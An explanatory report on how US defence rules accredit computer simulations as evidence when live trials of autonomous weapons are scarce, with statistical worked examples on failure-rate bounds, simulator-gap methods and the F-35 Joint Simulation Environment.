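# Accrediting simulation in place of scarce live trials of autonomous weapons

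## Why live trials are scarce and how a simulation is accredited

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Some homing torpedoes and missile-defence batteries do this, as do drones that carry their own target-recognition software. Before a government buys such a weapon in quantity, it wants to know how often the weapon will fail and under what conditions. The most direct evidence comes from live trials, in which the real weapon operates against real or surrogate targets, with or without a warhead. Live trials are few, and a weapon that succeeds in a handful of them could still have a substantial failure rate. Armed forces therefore also simulate thousands or millions of engagements on computers, and they need a rule for deciding when the results count as evidence about the real weapon.

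US rules call for verification, validation and accreditation, a procedure that took shape in the 1990s. Youngblood, Pace and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, trace it to a 1994 directive that made the military services address the credibility of their simulations, and to a 1996 instruction, DoDI 5000.61, that assigned the responsibilities. The US Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War in 2025) reissued the instruction in September 2024. That December it added DoDM 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for simulations that stand in for live test data.

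### What limits live trials

A live shot often uses up the weapon, the target and days on an instrumented range. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the money for required operational tests comes from the funds of the system under test, so every extra shot leaves less money to develop and buy that weapon. Under the same section, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, decides the number of test articles for major programmes.

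Range safety rules out some trials, whatever the budget. A range has to contain a weapon that goes wrong, and an autonomous weapon can go wrong by choosing the wrong target. Safety officers therefore clear the area of airliners, fishing boats and friendly vehicles that the weapon might mistake for targets, so the trial can't show whether it would have made that mistake. Secrecy also makes trials less realistic. Anyone who watches a range or listens to its radio traffic can learn how a weapon searches, what it emits and what defeats it, so testers hold back the most revealing modes and tactics.

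Enemy equipment is even harder to obtain. An interceptor should be tested against the missiles and jammers that an adversary fields now, but testers can't buy these from the adversary. The Department of Defense lists the lack of real threats and targets first among its examples of where simulation is critical to operational testing, ahead of scenarios too large or unsafe to stage.

These limits also make a live trial only a partial representation of combat. The target is usually a surrogate, such as a drone that flies roughly like a cruise missile. The scenario is scripted because the range crew has to know where everything will be, and the operators know they are being tested. DoDI 5000.98, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), calls for initial operational tests with trained operators "under realistic combat conditions",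 but a range can supply only some of those conditions. Even a perfect match between a simulation and every range trial would therefore show only that the simulation models the range accurately. Combat records help where they exist, and DoDM 5000.102 accepts them as live data.

In ordinary use, "live fire" means any firing of a real munition, but in American law live fire testing means testing survivability (whether a vehicle and its crew survive a hit) and lethality (whether a munition does the damage its designers intended). Firing a real missile at a target drone to see whether it finds the target is therefore operational testing. The Department of Defense requires live fire tests on a complete, combat-loaded system. The Secretary of Defense can waive that requirement where it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but the programme must then combine component tests, accredited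 simulation and, where appropriate, combat data.

### Three words and one seeker

DoDI 5000.61, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), gives the official definitions. Verification is checking that the programmers built a simulation as its designers specified. Validation is measuring how closely the simulation matches the real world for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for that use. An older guide, DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, illustrates the difference between verification and validation with a program meant to add two numbers. Verification establishes that the program adds them, and validation establishes that the sum is correct.

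A missile seeker can serve as an example (the numbers are invented). Engineers write a simulation of an infrared seeker to predict the distance at which it will lock on to a target. To verify the simulation, they check that the code gives the simulated sensor the field of view, noise level and update rate specified in the design document. To validate it, they take recordings from twelve flights in which an aircraft carried the real seeker towards a target, run the simulation under the same conditions, and compare its predictions with the recordings.

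| Condition | Flights | Average recorded lock-on | Average simulated lock-on | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | 10 | 7.6 km | 8.0 km | 0.4 km |
| Haze | 2 | 4.1 km | 6.9 km | 2.8 km |

Suppose the testers had agreed beforehand to accept a gap of up to 1 km. The average gap over all twelve flights is 0.8 km, so the simulation appears to pass even though it is badly wrong in haze. DOT&E lists averaging across conditions as a common pitfall for this reason, and wants testers to discuss where a simulation is and isn't valid. A sensible authority would accredit this one only for estimating lock-on distance in clear air.

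A simulation is therefore accredited for a specific use. If it is needed for another purpose, it has to go through the process again, although earlier paperwork may shorten the work. Validation measures the simulation's error, and accreditation is the decision about how much error to accept. Youngblood and colleagues called accreditation a management judgment.

### The procedure in DoDM 5000.102

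Accreditation begins with a statement of intended use. A working group under the programme manager lists every simulation that the evaluation will depend on and records what each is for, its proper conditions of use, its known limitations and who will accredit it. Under DoDI 5000.61, the statement of intended use should cover the class of problem, how analysts will apply the simulation and the kind of output they will draw from it. "Estimate lock-on distance against fighter-sized targets in clear air" is closer to the detail needed than "Support the evaluation of the missile", which is far too loose.

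The acceptability criteria are the standards that the simulation must meet. The operational test agency, the body in each military service that tests weapons as they would be used, writes them into an accreditation plan at the start of the process, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. DoDM 5000.102 sets no numerical threshold, so the agency itself would choose the 1 km in the seeker example. It writes the criteria early because testers who write them after seeing the comparison can always make them fit the result. Youngblood and colleagues observed in 2000 that accreditation authorities usually failed to specify their criteria early enough, or in enough detail, to guide the people building and checking the simulation.

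The criteria then shape a verification and validation plan. The plan lists the quantities on which testers will compare simulation and reality, the conditions they will vary, and any they will leave out that might still affect the result. It also states how much of the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the weapon is meant to work, the live data will cover. DOT&E reviews the plan for programmes it oversees and must have the final version at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official simulated runs.

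Collecting matched live data is the expensive part. The Department of Defense requires testers to run live and simulated events under matching conditions, spread them over as much of the envelope as possible, and calculate in advance how many they need. For the seeker, suppose that lock-on distances vary from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 0.5 km. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 km at the usual 5% significance level, the testers would need about two dozen flights. They have ten in clear air and two in haze. Where proper experimental design is impossible, the manual allows non-statistical methods if testers justify the sample size, and those with very few live shots will often rely on that allowance.

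Data used to create, fit or train a simulation may not be used to validate it, which limits the supply further. If the engineers had adjusted the simulated atmosphere until it reproduced the twelve flights, agreement with those flights would show only that the adjustment had worked. Yet under the manual, programmes should also use each new batch of live data to improve the simulation. A flight used for that purpose cannot then be used to validate the improved version, so a programme with twelve flights has to decide how many to use for each.

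The operational test agency then decides whether to accredit the simulation, except for survivability and lethality work, where the organisations that run those tests decide. The agency is separate from the programme manager, which is a safeguard, but much of its evidence comes from the programme's side. The programme manager funds and schedules the collection of live data and appoints the head of the working group, and the contractor may have built the simulation. DOT&E does not accredit the simulation, but it reviews the reports and analyses the data itself before deciding how far to use the simulation in its evaluation.

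The runs for record, the simulated runs whose results count in the official evaluation of the weapon, take place only after accreditation. Programmes under DOT&E's oversight must follow this order unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The reports must state the uncertainty in the results, the assumptions behind them and the live data that supported the validation.

### Where the live data run out

Validation is weakest where live data are missing, which is also where simulation is most attractive. The Department of Defense tells programmes to plan their live trials to minimise extrapolation. Where no live data exist, programmes may use sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed simulation, or expert review. They may also break a simulation into parts and validate each part and connection in the laboratory. They may use physical laws to extend results from one region of the envelope to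 another, provided that they understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

These rules are fairly permissive. Analysts must discuss results from regions without live data "in the context of limitations", and the absence of such data "may prevent" accreditation "in some instances". How reliable a simulation is in those regions depends on what the analyst is extrapolating. A radar echo weakens with distance according to a well-tested law, so few engineers would insist on a live shot at every range, but no comparable law describes how a target-recognition program will respond to a decoy it has never been exposed to.

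The threat model, the part of a simulation that represents enemy equipment and behaviour, is even harder to validate. The Department of Defense gives final authority for validating representations of foreign forces to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose staff know most about the enemy's equipment. But the agency cannot supply live data to compare with the simulation when a missile has never flown on an American range. In such cases, validation means checking the simulation against intelligence estimates.

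DoDM 5000.102 also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance variation and shrinks as simulated runs accumulate. Non-statistical, or systematic, uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors, so more runs do not reduce it. In a simulation, this second kind is simulator error, the difference between simulated and real results that remains after any number of runs.

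Suppose that the distances from single simulated runs of the seeker in clear air have a standard deviation of 0.5 km. The average of *n* runs then has a statistical uncertainty (a standard error) of 0.5/√*n* km, which is 50 metres after a hundred runs and half a metre after a million. More runs do not reduce the 0.4 km gap between simulation and flights. If the distances recorded in flight scatter by the same 0.5 km, ten flights place the true gap between about 0.04 and 0.76 km at 95% confidence. More flights would narrow that interval, but more simulated runs would not.

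The manual requires numerical estimates of both kinds of uncertainty even where comparison with live data is impossible, and it mentions Fermi estimates (rough calculations from educated guesses) as one aid. A rough estimate of simulator error is better than none, but it is still a guess, so readers of the final report should want to know which numbers came from matched flights.

### The law and the rules for autonomy

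A key theme of the simulation chapter in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) is that simulation is no substitute for operational testing. Congress had already written a version of that principle into law. Section 4171 bars a major weapons programme or an element of the ballistic missile defence system from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first limited batches, until it completes initial operational testing. For this purpose, operational testing "does not include an operational assessment based exclusively on" computer modelling, simulation or an analysis of programme documents.

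The limit applies only to one decision, the move to fuller production, and "exclusively" sets no proportion. A programme with five live shots and a million simulated ones has not relied exclusively on simulation. In practice, the safeguard is DOT&E, which must approve the adequacy of a major programme's operational test plans in writing beforehand and report to Congress afterwards on whether the testing was adequate. Legislators have doubted that internal policy is enough. In a passage on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, congressional conferees expressed concern that programmes were replacing real-world testing with models that nobody had verified, validated and accredited.

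Since December 2025, Section 218 of Public Law 119-60 has provided an alternative testing pathway that exempts programmes from initial operational testing, so the statutory exclusion of simulation-only assessments does not apply to them. The section's text appears in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an online copy of the statute with its notes. DOT&E keeps its access to raw data and its duty to evaluate independently, but it may not demand a particular test plan or approve tests in advance. How far the exemption reaches is less clear. The commentary site War on the Rocks described it as access without a guarantee for certain software and fast-moving programmes, while the statutory definition covers new programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" without requiring them to be designated. An autonomous weapon whose performance depends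 mostly on software is a likely candidate for the exemption.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The aim is to show that the weapon will function as intended against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. That is hard to show with a scripted trial against surrogate targets, and equally hard with a simulation whose threat model nobody has been able to check.

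The procedures for meeting it are in DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Simulations for these weapons go through the same accreditation as any other, and the test strategy must include simulation to cover infrequent and dangerous conditions. Testers also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The manual notes that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, which weakens the case for extrapolating from a few tested conditions to others. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually inside a simulator, until test procedures for them mature. Weapons built with these methods are still subject to the general rules on testing and accreditation.

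In the American procedure, a test agency accredits one simulation for one stated use. Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, instead applies controls mainly to the AI system itself. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for compliance.

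## Worked example: twenty live shots and a million simulated ones

A notional autonomous weapon has completed twenty live shots and a million simulated engagements without a failure. The buyer wants to know whether it fails less often than once in 10,000 engagements. Twenty live shots are far too few to show that. A million engagements by the real weapon would be more than enough, so the answer depends on how much evidence a simulated engagement provides about the real weapon.

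### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the weapon's failure rate is *p* and testers draw each engagement independently from a stated mix. Then *n* shots all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A weapon that fails 5% of the time would get through twenty shots without a failure about 36% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time would do so about 12% of the time. Twenty successes in twenty shots therefore don't rule out either failure rate.

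The upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, none a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 live shots with no failures. At one shot a day, that would take 82 years. A single failure among the twenty shots would raise the bound from 13.9% to 21.6%.

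Better statistical methods won't shrink these numbers much. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove the general version, which also covers records with failures, and show that it matches the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a classical method that nobody can improve on without adding randomness to the procedure. A bound below 13.9% requires more data or a further assumption.

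The 13.9% also applies only to the mix from which the testers drew the shots. If a tenth of the engagements in the intended mix involve jamming that the range can't reproduce, the weapon might fail in all of them, so twenty successful shots from the other nine-tenths would only bound the overall failure rate at 22.5%. An enemy could also choose to use jamming in most engagements.

### What the million runs describe

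The formula works for any independent trials, so a million simulated runs with no failures put an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate of the simulated weapon, but not of the real one. To apply such a bound to a real robot, Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator exactly represents the behaviour the robot will encounter, and they concede that this assumption never quite holds.

Suppose the weapon's recognition software mistakes a certain type of fishing boat for a patrol boat, and this causes a failure in one engagement in fifty. If the simulator's library of targets doesn't include that type of boat, the error won't appear in the million simulated runs, or in a million more. There is also about a two in three chance that it won't appear in the twenty live shots.

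Testers can look for such differences with matched pairs, each made up of a live shot and a simulated run under the same conditions. If the real weapon fails in an engagement, then either the simulated weapon fails as well or the two disagree. It follows that

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + disagreement rate

The sum is valid only if the upper bounds on both terms on the right hold. Testers can set each bound at 97.5% confidence, which leaves at most a 5% chance that either is wrong. The simulated failure rate is then at most 0.0004%. With no disagreement in twenty matched pairs, the disagreement rate is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or 16.8%. The bounds add up to 16.8% after rounding, which is worse than the 13.9% bound from the live shots alone. Importance sampling, which steers simulated runs towards rare failures, could lower the simulated bound, but that bound is already negligible.

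Dividing the 5% differently doesn't help either. The simulated weapon never failed, so a pair can disagree only when the live shot fails, and the twenty pairs contain the same information as the twenty shots. If testers treated the simulated failure rate as known and assigned the whole 5% to disagreement, they would get 13.9% again. Reaching 1 in 10,000 with the even split would take about 37,000 matched pairs, each including a live shot.

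Vincent and colleagues handle the problem by assuming that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than a tolerance, α, which they add to the simulated bound. To test this, they put the wrong amount of noise in a simulated walking robot's starting position and computed bounds with tolerances from 0 to 15 percentage points. Whenever the true difference in failure rates was within the tolerance, the bounds held at least as often as promised. The user has to supply α, though, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard. For the notional weapon, the method is circular because the simulated failure rate is practically zero, so choosing α practically means assuming a limit on the real failure rate, which is what the buyer wants to find out.

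A difference in failure rates can still be much smaller than the rate at which matched runs disagree. If a weapon failed at random in 5% of engagements, a perfect simulator of it would have the same failure rate, yet the two would disagree in 9.5% of matched pairs because the random failures would fall on different runs. Equal rates can also hide errors that cancel. A simulator that overestimates failures in rain and underestimates them at night may reproduce the overall failure rate on the range, then give the wrong rate once the share of night engagements changes.

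If the programme simulates several versions of the software and fields the one with the best result, some of that version's advantage will be luck. Vincent and colleagues show that if each of *m* versions has a bound at 95% confidence, the confidence in the lowest of the bounds can fall to 0.95^*m*, which is 60% for ten versions. They correct for this by requiring more confidence for each version, about 99.5% in this case. That is easy to achieve with a million simulated runs per version, but much harder with twenty live shots.

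### Measuring the gap instead of counting failures

A live shot yields far more data than success or failure, and some methods use it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, start a robot and a simple model of it from the same state, give both the same command, and measure the gap between where the robot ends up and where the model predicted. They repeat this *N* times and keep the largest gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*, a new gap drawn the same way will be no larger than this with probability at least 1 − ε.

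They then added random disturbances to the model, no larger than the measured gap, and checked in simulation that each controller still avoided obstacles and reached its goal. The controllers worked without further tuning on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a robot testbed at Georgia Tech.

The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure bound, so with twenty samples and 95% confidence, ε is 13.9%. If testers measured one gap per live shot, they could be 95% confident that in at least 86.1% of engagements the gap is no larger than the largest they measured. They would know nothing about its size in the rest. Even if the simulated weapon always succeeded with enough margin to absorb the largest measured gap, the upper bound on the real weapon's failure rate would still be 13.9%.

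Robot tests avoid this problem because samples are quick to collect. For the four-legged robot, each comparison spans a tenth of a second, so a short session yields many. One missile flight also has thousands of time steps, but they all share one target, one day's weather and one missile. They therefore aren't the independent draws from the mix of engagements that the guarantee requires.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the gap vary with the robot's state and the command it receives. They also allow for randomness. When they ran a controller from an earlier method that didn't, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot ended in collisions. But their gap is between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality, so accreditation depends on how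 good that assumption is.

The method also requires behaviour to change smoothly from one state to the next, with limited random variation. That may be reasonable for a robot's motion, but it is much less reasonable for recognition software, which can switch from one target to another after a small change in the image.

### Where simulation does save live shots

Simulation is more useful when the buyer asks about average performance, such as how close the weapon comes to its target. Suppose the twenty live shots missed by an average of 4.0 m. The simulator predicted an average miss of 3.4 m for the same engagements and 3.0 m over the million runs.

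The simulator's results are too optimistic by about 0.6 m on the matched shots. They also suggest that those twenty engagements were harder than the mix as a whole by about 0.4 m, so testers can correct the live average from 4.0 m to 3.6 m. A constant bias in the simulator doesn't affect this correction, because it shifts the 3.4 m and 3.0 m averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

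Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The general form includes a coefficient, β, that determines how much of the simulator's correction to apply:

estimate = live average + β × (simulated average over the extra runs − simulated average over the matched runs)

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of this estimate when β has its best value. With *n* matched pairs, *k* extra simulated runs, and a single live result that has variance σ², it is

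variance = (σ²/*n*) × (1 − *r*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the live and simulated results for the same engagement. When *k* is very large, using the simulated runs multiplies the variance by about 1 − *r*². Twenty live shots then give the same precision as 20/(1 − *r*²) live shots without simulation.

| Correlation *r* | Live shots that would give the same precision |
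| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 1,005 |

This is the best case for simulation, and a good simulator helps substantially, but the number of simulated runs matters less. At *r* = 0.9, a thousand simulated runs would make twenty live shots as informative as 97, and the other 999,000 runs would add the equivalent of eight more.

Twenty pairs also leave *r* uncertain. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate of 0.9 from twenty pairs is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.76 to 0.96. Paired with simulation, the twenty live shots could therefore be as informative as anywhere from 47 to 256 live shots alone.

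Luo and colleagues also propose training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation, but it uses up matched pairs. If the correlation starts at 0.5 and testers use ten of the twenty shots for training, it has to rise to about 0.79 just to match the precision they would have had without training. They might instead train on data from an earlier version of the weapon, if the relationship between simulated and real results still holds.

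### Results with real robots

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, which was originally designed to combine many machine-learning predictions with a few trusted measurements. The paper's version fixes β at 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the average error on the matched pairs. This helps only if the errors vary less than the live results do. If live and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

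Their robot was an arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects and built a 3D model of each from a photograph. They scored every attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). Each evaluation used sixty matched pairs and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated trials with other objects. They computed 90% confidence intervals.

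With a controller trained on a single task, the correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16 and reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. With a more general controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. As the number of simulated trials rose to 50,000, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. If the same reductions applied to the notional weapon, twenty live shots combined with simulation would give as narrow an interval as 25 to 27 live shots alone.

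The gain disappeared when Badithela and colleagues dropped one of the four starting positions from the evaluation of the general controller. The robot did well from the remaining three, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences in its scores. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the combined method did no better than the real trials alone. The robot, objects and simulator hadn't changed, so the correlation depends on the test conditions as well as the simulator. Testers therefore can't assume that a correlation measured in one part of the operational envelope holds in another.

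To get the correlations they did, Badithela and colleagues had to give the real and simulated controllers the same random seed and, for each real starting position, average the simulated results over twenty nearby positions. They warn against using Luo and colleagues' formula when live data are scarce, because it relies on a variance estimate that may be too low. In a trial where one simulator stood in for reality, the control-variate intervals could become less reliable as simulated runs were added.

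Claims that a simulator "correlates well with reality" often don't refer to the correlation between individual real and simulated attempts, which the variance formula needs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes an evaluation that compared real and simulated scores across four controllers. A high correlation of that kind shows that the simulator ranks controllers correctly, but not that it can predict individual attempts. *Physical AI* adds that a new version of a controller may reach situations outside the data used to check the simulator, so the check has to be repeated even if nobody has changed the simulator. For an autonomous weapon with regular software updates, twenty matched shots may soon be out of date.

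Both statistical methods also assume that the live trials are drawn at random from the same mix of conditions as the simulated ones. They rarely are, because some conditions are off limits and the Department of Defense wants test points spread across the envelope. Analysts would have to weight the results to recover the intended mix.

### Failures that nobody has seen live

The buyer originally asked about failures, and the variance formula doesn't work here. If each live shot scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the notional weapon's record is twenty zeros, which have no variance. Correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which here is zero divided by zero. An analyst who mistakenly put the observed variance into the formula would get an interval of zero width around a failure rate of zero.

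One live failure would hardly help, because the whole case for the simulator would then depend on that one shot. The estimated correlation would be 1 if the simulated weapon failed only in the same engagement, and −0.05 if it failed only in one other engagement.

Very different failure rates also limit the correlation. Suppose the real weapon fails once in 10,000 engagements and the simulated one once in a million. Even if every simulated failure matched a real one, the correlation could not exceed 0.1, and the variance would fall by only 1%. A simulator that leaves out most of the ways a weapon fails is of little use for estimating the failure rate, however well it predicts ordinary shots.

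Testers might instead measure the correlation on something they can observe, such as miss distance, and assume it also holds for failures. Sometimes it will, as when a failure is just a very large miss. But if the weapon fails by attacking the wrong object, the correlation in miss distance among successful shots is irrelevant. Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring extreme outcomes and targeting known failure modes are critical but outside the focus of their work.

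### Testing the parts

Parts are cheaper to test than whole weapons. Suppose that engineers divide the notional weapon into a seeker, recognition software, guidance and a fuze, and put each through 3,000 bench tests without a failure. If they calculate each bound at 98.75% confidence, so that all four hold together at 95%, each part's failure rate is at most about 0.15%. The four bounds add up to 0.58%, far below 13.9%. Lowering that total to 1 in 10,000 would take about 175,000 tests of each part without a failure, which is feasible for software but perhaps not for fuzes.

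The sum is valid even if the parts tend to fail together. But it requires that the bench tests give each part the inputs it would receive in flight, and that the weapon fails only when some part fails in a way the bench test would detect. Both are strong assumptions. For example, a slightly late seeker and slightly slow guidance may each pass their bench tests, but their combined delay may make the weapon miss its target.

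Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, try to relax the assumption about inputs. They have simulations and bench measurements of every component, but no test of the complete system. They begin with a bound on how far the simulated inputs differ from those in real use. For the first component, they search for the weighting of the bench measurements that, within that bound, puts the real output furthest from the simulated output. The result limits how wrong the next component's inputs can be, and they repeat the search for each component in the chain. Finally, they compute the highest failure rate compatible with the accumulated discrepancy.

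They tried this on eight mathematical benchmark problems, five of which had several components, and set the true failure rate to 1% in each. For comparison, they calculated an ordinary 95% bound from the simulated runs alone. They did forty runs in each of four configurations.

| Component models | Simulated inputs | Simulation-only bounds that were too low | Propagated bounds that were too low |
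| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Correct | 0% | 5% |
| Flawed | Correct | 22.5% | 0% |
| Exact | Biased | 67.5% | 0% |
| Flawed | Biased | 67.5% | 0% |

The third row is the most worrying for weapons. Every component model was exact, yet two-thirds of the simulation-only bounds were below the true failure rate because the simulated inputs didn't match those in use. The military equivalent is an accurate model of a weapon, run against a different mix of targets and in different weather than the weapon would face in use.

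The propagated bounds were almost always valid but very loose. Their averages ranged from about 1% to 93%, for a true rate of 1%. For the problems with several components, fourteen of the twenty averages were above 13.9%, the bound from twenty failure-free live shots alone. Reeb and colleagues say the bounds are larger than safety-relevant applications would typically require, and suggest using them as a check before expensive real-world testing.

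The guarantee also depends on conditions, chiefly that the bench measurements cover every input that can occur. The method handles signals that pass once through a chain, but a homing weapon works in a loop, because the seeker's output steers the weapon and so changes what the seeker detects next. Reeb and colleagues leave feedback loops to future work.

### Extending the results by physical law

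Extrapolation by physical law, which the Department of Defense's manual allows, also assumes that the same mechanism still governs the result in the untested conditions and that nothing new causes a failure there. For example, in clear air the infrared signal from a distant target falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a seeker that locks on to one target at 7.6 km should lock on to a target a quarter as bright at about 3.8 km.

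A law can also justify statements about rare events if it fixes the shape of a distribution. Suppose the notional weapon misses by 3.6 m on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and fails when it misses by more than 8.6 m, which is five standard deviations above the average. If the misses follow a normal distribution, the failure rate is about 3 in 10 million. With no assumption about the shape, Cantelli's inequality shows only that the failure rate is at most 3.8%. Both figures treat the average and the standard deviation as exactly known, but twenty shots can only provide estimates of them.

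Nearly all of the apparent safety therefore comes from assuming a normal distribution. That assumption is defensible when a miss is the sum of many small independent errors, such as sensor noise and gusts of wind. It fails when the recognition software picks the wrong target, because the weapon may then miss by hundreds of metres. Nuclear weapons laboratories reason in a similar way from margins and uncertainties, though for weapons whose physics they have studied for decades.

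### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics is the most direct way to count simulated runs as evidence. Before the live shots, an analyst states how probable each failure rate is. These probabilities are called the prior, and the analyst updates them with the results of the shots. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, twenty shots without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 13.3%, about the same as the bound calculated earlier. To get a tighter bound, the analyst has to put the simulation results into the prior.

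One method counts each simulated run as a fraction of a live shot. Even a small fraction, such as 3%, makes a million runs equivalent to 30,000 live shots, and the weapon then meets the target of 1 in 10,000. However, no measurement supports the 3%. The method also treats simulator error as though it averaged out over many runs, when an error such as omitting the fishing boat would be repeated in every run.

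A more realistic prior allows for the possibility that the whole simulator is wrong. Suppose the analyst gives some probability to the simulator being right, in which case the failure rate is practically zero. If it is wrong, the failure rate is equally likely to be any value within a stated range. After twenty live shots without a failure, the probability that the real failure rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is as follows.

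| Initial trust in the simulator | If wrong, failure rate is 0–100% | If wrong, failure rate is 0–5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.5% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

An analyst who gives the simulator only a 50% chance of being right can still declare the weapon good enough at 95% confidence if they believe a wrong simulator would probably mean a terrible weapon, because twenty successful live shots are strong evidence against a terrible weapon. An analyst who gives the simulator a 90% chance of being right, but expects any errors to be modest, can't make the same declaration from the same data. The live shots do little to settle which analyst has the better prior, since a weapon that fails once in a hundred engagements would still pass all twenty shots 82% of the time.

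## The F-35 and the Joint Simulation Environment

The operational test of the F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, is the best-documented recent American case of simulated runs for record, which are missions whose results count in the official evaluation. The F-35 is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot decides what to attack. Its testers used simulation because they couldn't assemble a modern enemy force on any range.

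Those missions took place in the Joint Simulation Environment, a government simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Schmidt (2024), then the head of DOT&E, told Congress that the evaluation covered 89 open-air missions, 75 live weapon events and 64 simulated missions. Thus, 42% of the missions were simulated.

### What the ranges lacked

*Joint Simulation Environment* (Smith, 2018), a Naval Air Systems Command briefing, reported that testers could not run "a significant percentage" of the F-35's test points on open-air ranges. One reason was the shortage of modern air defences. The ranges represent these with radar signal emulators, movable transmitters that imitate foreign air-defence radars. The F-35's testers had 16 emulators, and the programme had to bring 13 from Nevada for four trials off California in July 2020. DOT&E had warned in its annual report for 2019 that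 the emulators permanently assigned to each range, nine in Nevada and five in California, would be too few for some later F-35 tests.

Aircraft were also scarce. The main offensive missions called for eight F-35s, four to deal with enemy fighters and surface-to-air missiles and four to bomb ground targets. Each group of four was meant to fly a single version of the aircraft. In a heavily redacted test report, DOT&E (2024) recorded that 13 of the 20 valid missions departed from this plan because aircraft were waiting for repairs or spare parts or broke down on the day. The opposing force was meant to have four aircraft and several missile systems, but in five missions only three opposing aircraft took part. Smith argued that testers could no longer extrapolate from fights between a few aircraft to a theatre-wide battle.

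The test plan divided the main missions between the ranges and the simulator as follows.

| Mission | Open-air missions planned | Simulated missions planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined attack on fighters, air defences and ground targets | 24, later cut to 20 | 31 |
| Defence against crewed aircraft | 16 | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 2 | 22 |

The plan relied on the simulator for 22 of 24 missions against cruise missiles, and the F-35s flew only ten open-air sorties against them.

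A simulator also eases the secrecy problem, because simulated radars and jammers transmit nothing that an outsider could record. Crews can therefore use every mode that the software models.

### Inside the simulator

Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* (2023) describes the aircraft model, "F-35 in a Box", which runs the same software as the real jet's radar, electronic warfare system, cameras and communications. The model also includes the jet's sensor fusion program, which combines weak evidence from several sensors to identify targets that no single sensor would detect. Engineers don't have to guess how the aircraft's software would process a signal, but they do have to model the signal itself, including the effects of the antennas, the airframe and the atmosphere.

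As with the F-35, testers could run an autonomous weapon's recognition software unaltered in a simulator, but the simulated images would have to be accurate. An F-35 pilot might notice that something looked odd, while in an autonomous weapon any mistake in the images would directly affect the choice of target.

The 2018 design had eight high-fidelity F-35 cockpits, enough for the two groups of four in the offensive missions. Another six could serve as F-35s or, with lower fidelity, as other friendly or enemy aircraft. Each sat inside a five-metre dome where 11 projectors filled most of the pilot's field of view.

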